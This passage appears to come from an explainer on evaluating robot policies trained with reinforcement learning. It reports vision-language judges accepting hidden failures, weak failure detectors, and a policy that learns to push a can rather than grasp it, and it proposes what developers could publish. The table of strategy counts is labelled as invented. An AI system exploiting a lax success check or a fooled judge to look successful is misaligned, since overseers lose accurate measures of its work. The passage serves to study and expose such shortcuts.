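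The success check can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied a simulated arm that puts a cube in a tray, with a vision-language model judging the result. The arm used a simple scripted controller, not a VLA, and the judge did not influence its training. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. When the arm failed by leaving the cube hanging in the gripper above the tray floor, the judge accepted 31.1% of these failures as successes without the arm's training and 50.0% with it.

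The remaining failures had become harder to see. When the cube hung below the tray's rim, the rim could hide the gap underneath. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such cases but none of the 160 with the cube above the rim. Wrongly accepted failures still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, because so few attempts failed after training. But an error rate measured before training would have been a poor forecast. The same judge had accepted no failures in the team's first set of test images from the same camera angle.

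Failure detectors have a similar problem. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms. A detector fitted to one task had an AUROC of 0.62, which fell to 0.536 when the robot switched to another task with a newly fine-tuned policy. The task and the policy changed together, so we can't tell which caused the drop. A detector that also learned from the outcome of each run reached 0.656, which means it still gave a failed run a lower risk score than a successful one in about a third of comparisons.

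Such a detector should eventually stop flagging successful pushes, because each one counts as a success. It would also stop flagging scraped tables if the people or programs that judge the outcomes label those attempts as successes.

### What developers could record and publish

The most useful record would be a count of strategies at each checkpoint, meaning each saved version of the policy. For the can task it might look like this, with invented numbers for 100 test rollouts:

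| Method and result | Base policy | Halfway through RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasped, succeeded | 28 | 30 | 12 |
| Grasped, failed | 70 | 50 | 15 |
| Pushed, succeeded | 0 | 8 | 49 |
| Pushed, failed | 2 | 12 | 24 |

Reporting only the success rates would give 28%, 38% and 61%. The counts also show that the base policy already pushed occasionally, that pushing became the main strategy in the second half of training, and that grasping improved too, from 29% of attempts to 44%. Li and colleagues also trained π0.5 on eight RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, including the can task, and making the same table for that policy would show whether a different VLA finds the same shortcut.

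Developers could also publish the success check, including how close the can must be to the pot and whether it has to stand upright. Outsiders could then look for shortcuts before anyone trains a policy. If a vision-language model judges success, they would need its instruction, camera angle and threshold, and its error rate on failures from the latest checkpoint. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting missed failures both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures, since the two can move in opposite directions.

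The videos should include every test rollout, including failures, because selected clips can't show how common a behavior is. With 100 unselected videos from before RL and 100 from after, a reader could count the can policy's pushes in an afternoon.
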